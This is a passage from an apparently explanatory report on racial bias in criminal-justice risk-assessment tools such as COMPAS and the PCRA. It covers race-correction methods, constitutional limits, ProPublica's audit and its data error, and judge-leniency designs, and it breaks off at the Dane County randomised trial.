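Most designers respond to the legal risk by leaving race out of their models. Yang and Dobbie (2020) explain in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* why this does not remove the influence of race. In their invented example, a model predicts which defendants awaiting trial will miss a court date. Of the 50 Black defendants, 40 have a criminal record, compared with 15 of the 50 white defendants.

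When the model includes race, a record adds 54.1 percentage points to the predicted risk and being Black adds 33.0. When the designer deletes race, the weight on a record rises to 70.7 points. The increase follows from a standard formula in statistics:

weight without race = *b* + (*r* × *a*)

Here *b* is the weight on a record among people of the same race, *r* is the weight on race, and *a* measures how closely having a record tracks race. In the example, 73% of people with a record are Black, compared with 22% of those without one, so *a* is about 0.5. About half of the 33 points for race is therefore added to the weight on a record. That weight then reflects partly what a record predicts and partly the fact that having a record helps to identify who is Black.

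Excluding every input that correlates with race would solve this, but may leave a tool with no inputs. Yang and Dobbie examined 264,379 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which judges released a Black or white man before trial. They used inputs similar to those of the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used pretrial tool that excludes race, education and neighbourhood. Every input they tested correlated with race, including age, current charge and past convictions.

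### Two corrections that use race in training

Yang and Dobbie's two solutions both use race to estimate the weights but ignore it when scoring a defendant. The *colorblinding-inputs* model includes race when estimating the weights, so the other weights no longer absorb its effect. It then scores everyone using the same value for race, the population average. The *minorities-as-whites* model estimates its weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. Yang and Dobbie chose white defendants because biased policing may have distorted those defendants' records less.

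| Model in the invented example | Weight on a record | Average predicted risk, white | Average predicted risk, Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes race | 54.1 points | 20% | 80% |
| Race removed | 70.7 points | 32% | 67% |
| Colorblinding inputs | 54.1 points | 37% | 64% |
| Minorities as whites | 66.6 points | 20% | 53% |

Under either correction, a Black and a white defendant with the same record get the same score. A racial gap in average scores remains because a larger share of Black defendants have records. Yang and Dobbie do not consider that gap unwarranted, but they admit that neither method corrects a record that discriminatory policing has inflated.

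The corrections also make predictions somewhat less calibrated. In the example, the model that includes race matches each group's actual rate of missed court dates, while colorblinding underestimates the rate for Black defendants and overestimates it for white defendants. An auditor who follows Mayson or the defenders of a common threshold would count that as a defect. The defect would be less serious if the outcome data exaggerated Black defendants' risk.

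The effects in the New York data were much smaller. Yang and Dobbie simulated releasing the lowest-risk 50%, 70% or 90% of defendants under each model.

| Model in the New York data | Black share of those released (at 50%, 70%, 90% release) | Share of those released who missed court (at 50%, 70%, 90% release) |
|---|---|---|
| Includes race | 63.6%, 69.0%, 73.8% | 8.35%, 10.13%, 12.58% |
| Race removed | 69.5%, 71.8%, 74.3% | 8.38%, 10.20%, 12.61% |
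| Colorblinding inputs | 70.4%, 72.2%, 74.3% | 8.40%, 10.23%, 12.60% |
| Minorities as whites | 70.3%, 71.8%, 74.5% | 8.42%, 10.29%, 12.90% |

Black men made up 76% of the sample. At a 50% release rate, removing race raises their share of those released by almost six points, and colorblinding adds less than one more. The model without race would release about 63% of white defendants and 46% of Black defendants, a gap of 17 points that colorblinding would narrow to about 15. These changes would increase missed court dates only slightly, partly because none of the models predicts well. Even the one with race explains less than 5% of the variation in who misses court.

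The case for minorities-as-whites is weaker. At a 70% release rate, it releases a slightly smaller share of Black defendants than simply removing race does (71.75% against 71.83%) and leads to more missed court dates. Some inputs also predicted missed court dates differently for the two groups. A property charge was associated with a slightly lower chance of missing court among all defendants but a slightly higher one among white defendants. Weights estimated from white defendants may therefore fit Black defendants poorly for reasons unrelated to policing. When Yang and Dobbie predicted rearrest, however, this model increased Black releases more than twice as much as colorblinding did.

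Yang and Dobbie estimate that if judges released 50% of defendants, colorblinding would have freed 3,500 more Black defendants across the city and led to 76 more missed court appearances. Those totals seem to apply the percentage changes to all 379,048 cases that had a bail hearing. If the changes were applied only to the half whom judges would release, the totals would be about 1,700 and 38. Because the simulation fixes the total number of releases, each additional Black defendant released means one more white defendant detained, which could matter in court.

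### The constitutional defence of race in training

Yang and Dobbie argue that their corrections serve the purpose of the ban on racial classification, which is to stop governments from treating otherwise similar people differently because of race. A model that omits race treats them differently indirectly, through its inflated weights, and using race in training prevents this. They also argue that strict scrutiny should not apply. Courts have not applied it in every case where officials consider race, and one exception is when police circulate a suspect's description. In redistricting cases, awareness of race triggers strict scrutiny only if race overrides the usual principles for drawing districts.

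Law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whom Yang and Dobbie quote, argue instead that the training step explicitly discriminates by race in order to prevent the effects of discrimination later. Yang and Dobbie's answer is persuasive for the individual score, since an official can produce it without knowing the defendant's race. It is less complete for the choice of model, because an agency that adopts colorblinding in order to release more Black defendants has a racial goal, even if its formula treats everyone alike. Huq thinks current law does not settle whether simply making race available as an input is unconstitutional.

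### Separate thresholds after *Students for Fair Admissions*

Huq expects separate thresholds for each race to be vulnerable under strict scrutiny because they use race openly when the decision is made. Two defendants with the same score would be treated differently solely because of race. A benign purpose does not exempt a racial classification from strict scrutiny. Hellman's proposal to count unstable housing only against white defendants faces the same problem, although she thinks the law is more permissive than designers assume.

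The Supreme Court made such policies harder to defend in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The Court found the universities' goals too vague to measure and their racial categories imprecise. It also objected that the programmes disadvantaged some applicants because of race, relied on stereotypes and had no end date. Admissions had been the leading example of a racial classification that survived strict scrutiny, and Yang and Dobbie had cited it as an example in 2020.

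Huq's thresholds would face several of these objections. The net burden is measurable in principle, but nobody has the data on spillovers. A lower threshold for white defendants disadvantages them because of race. It also assumes that jailing any Black defendant does more harm to others than jailing any white defendant, even though a Black defendant may live alone while a white defendant supports four children. A court would ask why the county did not raise the threshold for everyone with dependants, which would address part of the harm without classifying anyone by race.

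The decision left room for race-based remedies for specific, identified violations of the law. A police department that a court had found liable, as in *Floyd*, could argue that a tool trained on its unlawful stops needed a racial correction. The correction would have to match the damage those stops did to the data and end once better data was in use. Few agencies have such a finding against them, and general evidence of unequal policing would not be enough.

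*Students for Fair Admissions* did not decide whether a government may adopt a race-neutral rule because of its expected racial effects, which is closer to what an agency does when it replaces a tool after an audit. A federal appeals court upheld a similar rule in *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), where a Virginia school board had dropped an entrance exam and reserved places for pupils from each middle school, partly to diversify its intake. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in February 2024, with two justices dissenting, so the question remains open nationally. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued that year in *The Magnet-School Wars and the Future of Colorblindness* that a ban on race-neutral rules with such goals would conflict with the Court's precedents.

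More recent work on risk tools suggests a justification that does not depend on race. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argued in 2026 that rearrest is a poor measure of crime, which gives a county a reason to replace a tool that relies on minor drug arrests. The county might have found the problem through an audit by race, but it could defend the new tool as a better forecast of crime.

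## Audits that compare scores with later arrests

A county that wants to replace or defend a tool first has to know how large the racial gap is. The most common way to measure it is to look back at people the tool scored a few years ago. An auditor collects the scores, matches each person to later arrest or court records, adds race, and picks a follow-up period and a cut-off. The auditor can then calculate flag rates, false positive rates and precision for each group, as in the worked example. This is fairly cheap because the agency usually holds the records already. But the auditor's choices, such as the follow-up period and cut-off, can change the results, as can mistakes in matching the records.

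### ProPublica's audit of COMPAS

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) begins with two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old arrested after picking up a child's bicycle and scooter, scored 8 out of 10 on COMPAS. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old arrested for shoplifting who had served five years for armed robbery, scored 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse.

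The pair is memorable but is weak evidence about race, because the two also differed in age, and separating the effects of race and age takes thousands of cases. ProPublica's own analysis, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, found that age was the strongest predictor of a higher score. Defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to score above "low".

The reporters used a public records request to get the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 whom the county had scored before trial, since it used COMPAS mainly for pretrial release decisions. They then matched names and dates of birth to court records up to 1 April 2016. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. They used the sheriff's labels for race. They counted a new arrest if it led to a jail booking within two years, but excluded traffic tickets and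 arrests for missing court.

After exclusions, ProPublica's sample had 7,214 people who seemed to have two years of follow-up. COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted both medium and high scores as flags because, according to the manufacturer's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores.

| Broward County, 2013–14 | Black defendants | White defendants |
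|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Flag rate | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| Share of people with a new arrest whom COMPAS missed | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who had no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to be flagged. When only scores of 8 to 10 counted as a flag, they were three times as likely.

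The reporters also ran a regression to see whether other differences explained the higher scores. Black defendants were 45% more likely to score above "low" than white defendants of the same age and sex with the same number of past offences, the same level of charge and the same later record. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the regression left out drug problems, work history and schooling, which COMPAS also uses. Some of the 45% may come from those inputs. If so, the gap would still be harmful, but an auditor would know where to look for its cause.

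### Northpointe's reply and an error both sides missed

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, responded in July 2016 with its own analysis of the same records. Its statisticians argued that the tool had predictive parity, meaning that the Black and white defendants it flagged were about equally likely to be arrested again. The company also complained that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy. The counts behind the table give an overall accuracy of 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

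Both sides calculated their chosen measures correctly, but the data file they shared contained an error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found it by plotting defendants' COMPAS screening dates. The court records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody screened after 1 April 2014 could have a full two years of follow-up. ProPublica dropped the people screened after that date who had no new arrest but kept 998 who had one. Removing the 998 lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1% to 36.2%.

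Removing the 998 people leaves the false positive rates unchanged, because they count only people without a new arrest, and all of the 998 had one. The share of rearrested people whom COMPAS failed to flag hardly changes, because it had flagged 62% of the 998 and 63% of the rearrested people who belonged in the file. Precision, the share of flagged people who were rearrested, falls from 63% to 55% for Black defendants and from 59% to 49% for white defendants. The error therefore did not affect ProPublica's main finding, but it inflated precision, the measure Northpointe had used in its defence.

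Neither Northpointe's statisticians nor the two criminal justice academics and court administrator who published a separate rejoinder noticed the mistake. Barenstein describes the file as perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. Chouldechova used it, and Corbett-Davies and colleagues used it to estimate how much equalising false positive rates would raise violent crime. Any result that depends on the base rate may need recalculating. Even the corrected data include very few people with screening dates in June and July 2013, a gap that was already in the county's original records.

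Chouldechova's formula can separate the corrected gap into three factors. The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.9 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates alone would make it about 1.7 times as high. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the Black defendants who had a new arrest (a little over 70%, against about 50% for white defendants), which multiplies the ratio by 1.4. Its precision was higher for Black defendants, which multiplies the ratio by about 0.8. Northpointe could therefore attribute much of the gap to base rates, provided that arrests measure crime equally well for both races.

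### Whether chance could explain a gap

Some of any gap may be luck. The usual test divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that would often turn up by chance if the tool flagged both groups at the same underlying rate:

z = (flag rate in A − flag rate in B) / √[*p* × (1 − *p*) × (1/*n*A + 1/*n*B)]

Here *p* is the flag rate for both groups together, and *n*A and *n*B are the numbers of people in groups A and B. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction less than 5% of the time.

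In the worked example the flag rates are 50% and 30%, so *p* is 40%. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points and z is about 9. With 50 people in each group, the standard error is 9.8 points and z is about 2, which is barely significant. If the tool had flagged 24 of the 50 people in A instead of 25, z would be about 1.8 and the gap would not be significant.

A confidence interval gives a better idea of how much the auditor knows. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 16 to 24 points with 1,000 people per group, and from about 1 to 39 points with 50. With 50 people per group, a test would miss a true gap of 20 points nearly half the time, so a small county that announces "no significant disparity" may have had too few defendants to find one.

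Differences in violent rearrest are harder to detect because violent arrests are rare. Skeem and Lowenkamp (2016), in *Risk, Race, & Recidivism*, found that 9% of the Black people and 6% of the white people in their sample on federal supervision had a new arrest for violence. An auditor would need about 1,200 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, compared with just over 90 per group for a gap between 50% and 30%. Catch rates need even larger samples because they count only people who had a violent arrest, and a group of 1,000 with a 6% base rate contains just 60 of them.

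Small samples weaken some of the evidence on Hispanic defendants. *The Biased Algorithm* (Hamilton, 2019) uses ProPublica's data to compare Hispanic defendants with everyone else. On the violence score, none of the Hispanic defendants at 7 or 10 had a new violent arrest, although some at 8 and 9 did. Hamilton reads this as a sign that the score works badly for the group. But ProPublica's violence sample had at most 643 people who were neither Black nor white, so there were probably very few Hispanic defendants at each of the top scores, and violent arrests were uncommon. If five people scored 10 and each had a 30% chance of a violent arrest, there would be no arrests among them about one time in six. An auditor would do better to merge neighbouring scores, or at least to report the number of people beside each percentage.

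In a very large sample, even trivial differences can be statistically significant. Skeem and Lowenkamp followed more than 33,000 people, and the average follow-up was 1,041 days for white people and 1,032 for Black people. This nine-day difference was highly significant but had no practical importance. They therefore used a stricter significance threshold (a probability of 0.1% instead of the usual 5%) and relied mainly on the size of each difference.

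In Broward County, the gap in false positive rates has a z of about 13, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap in precision, the share of flagged defendants who were later arrested, has a z just under 1.96 on ProPublica's original counts, which is consistent with Northpointe's claim of parity. On Barenstein's corrected figures, z is about 2.8. Flagged Black defendants were more likely to be arrested than flagged white defendants, and the error in ProPublica's data had made this gap look smaller. The gap could arise even if individual scores were well calibrated, because white defendants' scores clustered towards the low end, so flagged white defendants were more likely to be only just above the cut-off.

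### Whether the tool predicts within each race

In the second of the three steps in disparate impact law, after a racial gap is established, an agency can try to justify the tool by showing that it predicts later arrests. Auditors usually check whether the tool ranks people well by risk within each race, and whether people with the same score are later arrested at the same rate regardless of race.

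To assess ranking, these audits use AUC or a similar measure. ProPublica took pairs of defendants and found that COMPAS ranked them correctly 62.5% of the time if they were white and 62.3% if they were Black. These figures are almost equal, but both are low. Random ranking would be correct 50% of the time, and Northpointe's own rule of thumb called anything below 70% low to moderate.

Good ranking does not guarantee useful scores either. Hamilton gives the example of a tool that scores every future reoffender 2 out of 10 and everybody else 1. Its AUC would be perfect, yet it would label every future reoffender low risk.

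Researchers use a method from educational testing to check whether a score means the same thing across racial groups. They predict arrest from the score alone, then add race, then add a term that lets the effect of the score differ by race. If adding race improves the prediction, people with the same score have different arrest rates by race. If the last term improves it, each extra point on the score corresponds to a larger increase in the likelihood of arrest for one group than for the other.

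Skeem and Lowenkamp applied this method to the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which the federal courts use to guide supervision. Federal prisons use a separate tool, PATTERN. Lowenkamp worked for the office that developed the PCRA. The study matched each Black person with a white person of the same age, sex and type of offence, and followed everyone for at least a year.

The results favoured the tool. Its AUC for violent arrest was 72% for Black people and 75% for white people. At most scores, the predicted rates of any new arrest were almost identical for the two groups. The clearest difference was that the PCRA somewhat overestimated violence by white people. Among those it rated moderate risk, 14% of white people and 16% of Black people had a new violent arrest.

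Hamilton used the same method on COMPAS and reached the opposite conclusion for Hispanic defendants. Each extra point on the general score raised their chance of a new arrest less than it did for other defendants, and the violence score overestimated their risk. Among defendants rated high risk, 57% of Hispanic defendants were arrested again, compared with 75% of the others. Both percentages are probably too high, because the data came from the file with the two-year error.

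The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions, partly because the studies used different thresholds for statistical significance. Hamilton's result for the general score had a p-value of 0.015, which would not have counted as significant under Skeem and Lowenkamp's stricter threshold. Skeem and Lowenkamp's test of whether the PCRA predicts any arrest more strongly for one race had a p-value of about 0.0011, which narrowly missed their threshold but was well below the usual 0.05. Their case for the PCRA therefore depends on the differences being small, and the evidence for that is good.

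A bigger difficulty is that Hamilton's "non-Hispanic" comparison group combined white defendants with Black defendants, who had much higher arrest rates. ProPublica had fitted a model of time to arrest that compared Hispanic defendants with white ones, and it found no significant difference in what a medium or high score meant. That model also had few Hispanic defendants, so it cannot rule out a real difference, but it suggests that much of Hamilton's contrast could come from the makeup of the comparison group. An auditor should compare each group separately with white defendants before concluding that a tool fails one of them.

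Each of these results comes from one county or agency, and a tool can behave differently elsewhere. *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race* (Hamilton, 2021) compares two samples, together covering more than 200,000 defendants whom courts assessed with the Public Safety Assessment. Most people in the Illinois sample are Black, and most in the Kentucky sample are white. For both samples, the study tests whether the tool puts a larger share of Black defendants in the higher risk categories, whether a score means the same for each race, and whether accuracy and error rates differ by race. If a gap appears in only one place, the auditor has reason to suspect local policing or record-keeping. A gap in both makes the formula's inputs the more likely cause, though the two places differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove it.

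### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Even if a tool is valid, another may predict arrests about as well with a smaller difference between racial groups. The professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which Skeem and Lowenkamp quote, advise choosing the test with the smaller group difference if two are equally valid and cost about the same.

The first step is to find which inputs produce the gap. On the PCRA, Black people scored on average 1.1 points higher than the white people matched to them, on an 18-point scale. Criminal history accounted for 66% of that difference, and employment and education for 28%. Substance abuse, attitudes and social networks contributed very little. Without matching, the difference was 1.9 points, because the Black people in the sample were younger and more often male, and being young adds points. Matching helps isolate race,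 but people receive their actual scores, so an audit of the tool's impact should report the larger figure first.

Individual items can also warrant scrutiny. The PCRA counts being unmarried as a social problem, but Skeem and Lowenkamp suggest that being unmarried may indicate less about a Black person's social ties because it is more common among Black Americans. An auditor could drop that item and check whether predictions become less accurate.

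The auditor next builds alternative versions and compares them at the same total number of flags, because a version could otherwise shrink the gap merely by flagging fewer people. Suppose an auditor does this for groups A and B from the worked example, and each version flags 800 of the 2,000 people.

| Invented versions of the tool | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Gap in flag rates | Flagged people with a new arrest |
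|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tool | 500 | 300 | 20 points | 480 |
| Without neighbourhood | 460 | 340 | 12 points | 476 |
| Without neighbourhood or minor past arrests | 420 | 380 | 4 points | 440 |

Dropping neighbourhood looks like an easy choice because it removes two-fifths of the gap and misses four more rearrests, a difference well within chance. Dropping minor arrests as well is a harder decision. The tool would then find 440 rearrests instead of 480. Flagging 800 people at random would find 320, so the tool would lose a quarter of its advantage over guessing.

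Statistics cannot determine how much loss is acceptable. A county could argue under the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow version of the test that even four missed rearrests make the alternative less effective, but it would struggle to defend the current tool under a looser reading. The auditor should at least set the tolerance before looking at the results, and the confidence interval for the loss should fall within it. Finding "no significant difference in accuracy" does not prove that two tools are equally accurate, because almost any two tools would pass that test in a small sample.

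Trying many versions also creates a risk that the best-looking one owes some of its advantage to luck. With 1,000 people per group, the gap in flag rates has a standard error of about two percentage points, which is large enough to affect which of a hundred versions looks best. The remedy is to choose the version on one set of defendants and measure its gap on another.

Actual searches for alternative models suggest that a tool can often be changed without losing accuracy. In one such search, Yang and Dobbie compared models in New York City and found that removing race reduced accuracy very little. *Actuarial Injustice* (Ciccolini, 2018), a master's thesis at Columbia University, examined another New York tool, which predicted whether defendants would be rearrested for a felony before trial. It predicted acceptably for every racial group, but Black defendants had higher average scores. Only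 one of its eight inputs, whether the person had any prior arrests, was a significant predictor. A new model that used only the number of prior arrests performed just as well.

A simpler model is easier to inspect, but it may not be fairer. Among the PCRA's criminal-history items, the number of prior arrests had the largest racial difference. A tool built on prior arrests alone could match the original's accuracy but have a wider racial gap. Skeem and Lowenkamp similarly warn that removing inputs such as employment because they are controversial may leave mostly criminal history. Auditors therefore have to measure the gap again after every change.

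### What later arrests leave out

In every figure, these audits count a new arrest as a new crime. Ciccolini concludes that a tool is really forecasting police activity if it is trained on police data and predicts an outcome that depends on the police. Skeem and Lowenkamp reject that explanation for the PCRA. They point out that the racial makeup of robbers in victims' descriptions closely matches that in arrest records. They add that the PCRA's questions about work, drugs and attitudes improve its predictions even after accounting for criminal history, and that similar tools also predict the offences people admit to.

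The evidence from victims is the strongest of these, but it covers robbery, not drug possession, where police have far more discretion. The argument about work and drugs is weaker, since people without jobs may spend more time where officers can see them. The PCRA results for violence are reasonably reassuring. An audit of "any arrest", which most of the COMPAS figures measure, deserves much less confidence.

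A score can also affect the outcome it predicts. Federal probation officers know a person's PCRA score and watch high scorers more closely, which could prevent offences or detect more of them. Skeem and Lowenkamp checked for this by adding cases in which a court revoked someone's supervision, a decision over which officers have considerable influence, and found much the same pattern for both races. The problem is more basic for people in jail, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released.

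These audits also don't show how anyone used the scores. ProPublica counted a score of 5 or higher as a flag, but a Broward County judge might have released everyone below 8 or ignored COMPAS entirely. To learn whether a false positive led to jail time, an auditor needs the judge's decision as well as the score.

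## Studies of how judges use scores and of outcomes nobody can see

Judges' decisions complicate an audit because they determine both whether a high score leads to jail and whose later conduct anyone can observe. A defendant held until trial cannot miss a court date and has little chance of a new arrest, so auditors cannot see what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A judge may also follow the score for defendants of one race and override it for those of another, and auditors cannot detect this by comparing scores with arrests. Most research on both problems uses bail data.

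### How detention distorts the figures

In an invented example, 100 Black and 100 white defendants all score 7, and half of each group would have a new arrest if released. The judge detains 40 of the Black defendants, including 30 who would have had a new arrest, and 10 of the white defendants, including 7 who would have. Among those released, 20 of 60 Black defendants (33%) and 43 of 90 white defendants (48%) have a new arrest. An auditor who sees only released people would conclude that a 7 exaggerates the risk of Black defendants, even though the two full groups have the same risk. If the judge had instead detained people for reasons unrelated to risk, the released groups would have had similar rearrest rates. The auditor cannot tell from the arrest records how the judge chose whom to detain.

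*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that past bail decisions censor the outcomes that designers want their tools to predict. This censoring can therefore distort a tool as well as an audit of it.

### Learning from lenient judges

Where a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. If one judge released nearly everyone, the misconduct rate among those released would be close to the rate for all defendants, including those whom other judges would have jailed. Few courts have such a judge, so Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, estimate that rate by extrapolating from the most lenient judges available.

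Suppose four judges hear similar groups of Black defendants.

| Share of defendants the judge releases | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 60% | 20% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 29% |

A straight line through these points reaches 32% at a release rate of 100%, so the estimated base rate is 32%. An auditor who looked only at the people released by the judge who released 70% of defendants would have estimated 23%.

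The line might bend beyond the most lenient judge, but the resulting error is limited. Of every 100 defendants before that judge, 26.1 are released and commit misconduct. Anywhere from none to all of the 10 in jail might have done so if released, so the base rate must be between 26.1% and 36.1%. If the most lenient judge released only 70%, the range would be 16.1% to 46.1%. The method therefore works best in courts where some judges release almost everyone.

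Auditing a tool requires two such estimates for each race. One is the base rate, *μ*. The other, *ρ*, is the share of defendants whom the tool recommends releasing and who would commit misconduct if released. The auditor already knows *t*, the share whom the tool recommends releasing, because it scores everyone. Then:

recommended release rate among people who would commit misconduct = *ρ* / *μ*

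recommended release rate among people who would not = (*t* − *ρ*) / (1 − *μ*)

Arnold and colleagues define algorithmic discrimination as the average gap in recommended release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way. They subtract the Black rate from the white rate separately for defendants who would commit misconduct if released and for those who would not. They then average the two differences, weighting each by that group's share of all defendants.

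### Results from New York City

The data cover 595,186 cases that came before 268 New York City bail judges between November 2008 and November 2013. Arnold and colleagues tested a machine-learning model that they had built themselves and that the city's judges were not using. They trained it on released defendants, using details of the charge and criminal history but not race, ethnicity or gender. They set its cut-off so that it would release 73% of defendants, the same share as the judges had released.

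The tool recommended release for white defendants 10.4 percentage points more often than for Black defendants. Among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, the gap was 7.9 points. A simpler model similar to a widely used pretrial tool had a gap of 6.7 points.

The published estimates also show where the gap arises. The last two rows of this table are based on the assumption that the groups were the same size, and this assumption reproduces the published gap to within about 0.1 points.

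| New York City estimates | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Would commit misconduct if released (*μ*) | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Recommended for release and would commit misconduct (*ρ*) | 22.6% | 21.3% |
| Recommended release rate among those who would commit misconduct | 65% | 49% |
| Recommended release rate among those who would not | about 85% | about 82% |
| Precision of the tool's recommendations to detain | about 55% | about 69% |

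Most of the gap is among people who would have missed court or been arrested again. The tool was much more likely to treat white defendants in this group leniently. The difference among people who would have appeared in court and had no new arrest was not statistically significant, so an audit focused on false positive rates, like ProPublica's, might have found little wrong.

Auditors who solve the selective labels problem still have to choose a fairness measure. An audit of precision would have reached yet another conclusion, because the Black defendants whom the tool would detain were more likely to commit misconduct than the white defendants it would detain. A vendor could cite this as evidence that the tool was no harsher on Black defendants. Arnold and colleagues' measure combines error rates, so it also has the base-rate problem. For groups A and B in the worked example, it would show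 a gap of almost 14 points even though the tool's precision and catch rate are the same for both.

The 7.9-point gap would have been 1.2 points smaller if it had been calculated from released defendants alone, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Arnold and colleagues conclude that missing outcomes could have caused little bias in New York. That is reassuring for audits of places with similar release rates, but a court that jails half of its defendants has far more missing outcomes.

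The method also works on judges' own decisions. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of New York's racial gap in release rates to the disparate impact of judges' decisions. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) trace a tool's racial gap to inputs that differ by race among people who would behave the same way. Removing those differences eliminated the measured discrimination. The predictions also became more accurate, because the method corrected for the missing outcomes. An auditor could offer a tool built this way as a less discriminatory alternative, though its designers would have to use race to find the differences.

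### What the judge design requires

First, cases must be assigned to judges close to randomly. If lenient judges tended to hear less serious cases, the line through their misconduct rates would partly reflect differences in the cases. Arnold and colleagues checked the assignment of cases in New York by comparing judges who sat in the same court at the same time.

Judges must also affect misconduct only through the decision to release. That assumption would fail if lenient judges ordered more supervision or court-date reminders, because the people they released would then behave better than if another judge had released them. The auditor also needs enough judges, including some who release most defendants of each race, so a rural county with two judges could not use the design.

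The method does not correct for unequal policing either, since misconduct in the New York data includes any new arrest.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. The version it adopted in March 2011 used twelve questions to produce a score from 0 to 24. A pending case added 7 points, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Judges learned only whether a defendant was low risk (0 to 5), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more). *Who decides?* (McKay 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, reports that in the months before June 2011, about 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released only 32% of those defendants without money bail. That June, the legislature recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation about high-risk defendants.

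Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction, since the scoring formula stayed the same. She compared how bail decisions shifted for low- and moderate-risk defendants with how they shifted for high-risk defendants, whose recommendation had not changed. The new recommendation raised the share released without money bail by 10 to 15 percentage points.

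She also compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. After the reform, those just below were 13.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Before the reform, when the two groups differed only in their risk label and a few related facts, the gap was 6.1 points. The recommendation therefore added about 7.6 points to a baseline of 16%. Some judges may not have looked at the risk level until the law required it. Adjusting for that lowers the estimate to 6.2 points.

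Judges already had the risk level, so Albright thinks the recommendation protected them from criticism. If a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, the judge can blame the legislature.

The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail decisions by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the reform, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races received lenient bail at similar rates, but afterwards the rate was about 10 points higher for white defendants. If judges had always followed the recommendation, the overall racial gap would have been 3.3 points, because more Black defendants scored 14 or above. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so nearly two-thirds of it came from judges' departures from the recommendation.

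Albright finds that most of the difference was between judges, rather than in how individual judges treated Black and white defendants. Judges who heard more cases with Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. An invented example shows how this can produce a statewide gap. In one county, judges release 60% of both Black and white defendants without money bail, and 100 of the 1,000 defendants are Black. In another, judges release 40% of both groups, and 500 of the 1,000 defendants are Black. Across the two counties, 53% of white defendants and 43% of Black defendants avoid money bail.

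Law professor Megan Stevenson's earlier study of the same reform fits this account. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report that she found rural defendants had been about 8 points more likely to be detained than those in cities and suburbs. The gap shrank and then reversed, partly because rural areas responded more to the law. An auditor would therefore need to know which judge decided each case, because training one biased judge is a different remedy from persuading a whole city's courts to follow a statute.

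The reform widened the gap but also increased lenient bail for Black defendants. An audit that reported only the gap would omit that gain, which would count under Huq's test of net benefit to Black people.

### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia judges had similar discretion over the state's sentencing form, which was meant to divert low-risk offenders from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that after the state adopted risk assessment, judges lengthened sentences for people with higher scores and shortened them for people with lower scores. But judges also departed systematically from the recommendations, and there was no detectable fall in incarceration or gain in public safety. Judges relied on the scores less over time, so an audit in the first year of a tool's use might overstate its effect.

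Age explains some of the judges' departures from the recommendations. Young people tend to score as higher risk, but judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency. In simulations where judges strictly followed the recommendations, the chance of incarceration fell, but reoffending rose slightly and young people received relatively longer sentences. An override is therefore not necessarily a mistake, because the judge may be pursuing a goal that the score doesn't account for.

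The abstract of a 2021 talk by Stevenson, hosted by the Harvard Data Science Initiative, reports racial disparities both in the Virginia scores and in how judges applied them. Albright also cites the study as evidence that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than Black defendants with the same score. An auditor would have to separate this racial difference from leniency towards younger defendants. If the Black defendants were younger on average, as in the federal data on the PCRA, leniency towards youth would tend to narrow the racial gap and could hide unequal treatment of Black and white defendants of the same age.

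### The randomised trial in Dane County

Neither Kentucky nor Virginia chose at random which cases would have a score or recommendation, so something else might explain the changes. Dane County, Wisconsin, agreed to a trial that avoids this problem. The county's justice council was worried about racial disparities. Black residents made up 5% of the population but 44% of referrals to pretrial services between 2018 and 2020, according to *Advancing Pretrial Justice*, from Harvard's Government Performance Lab.

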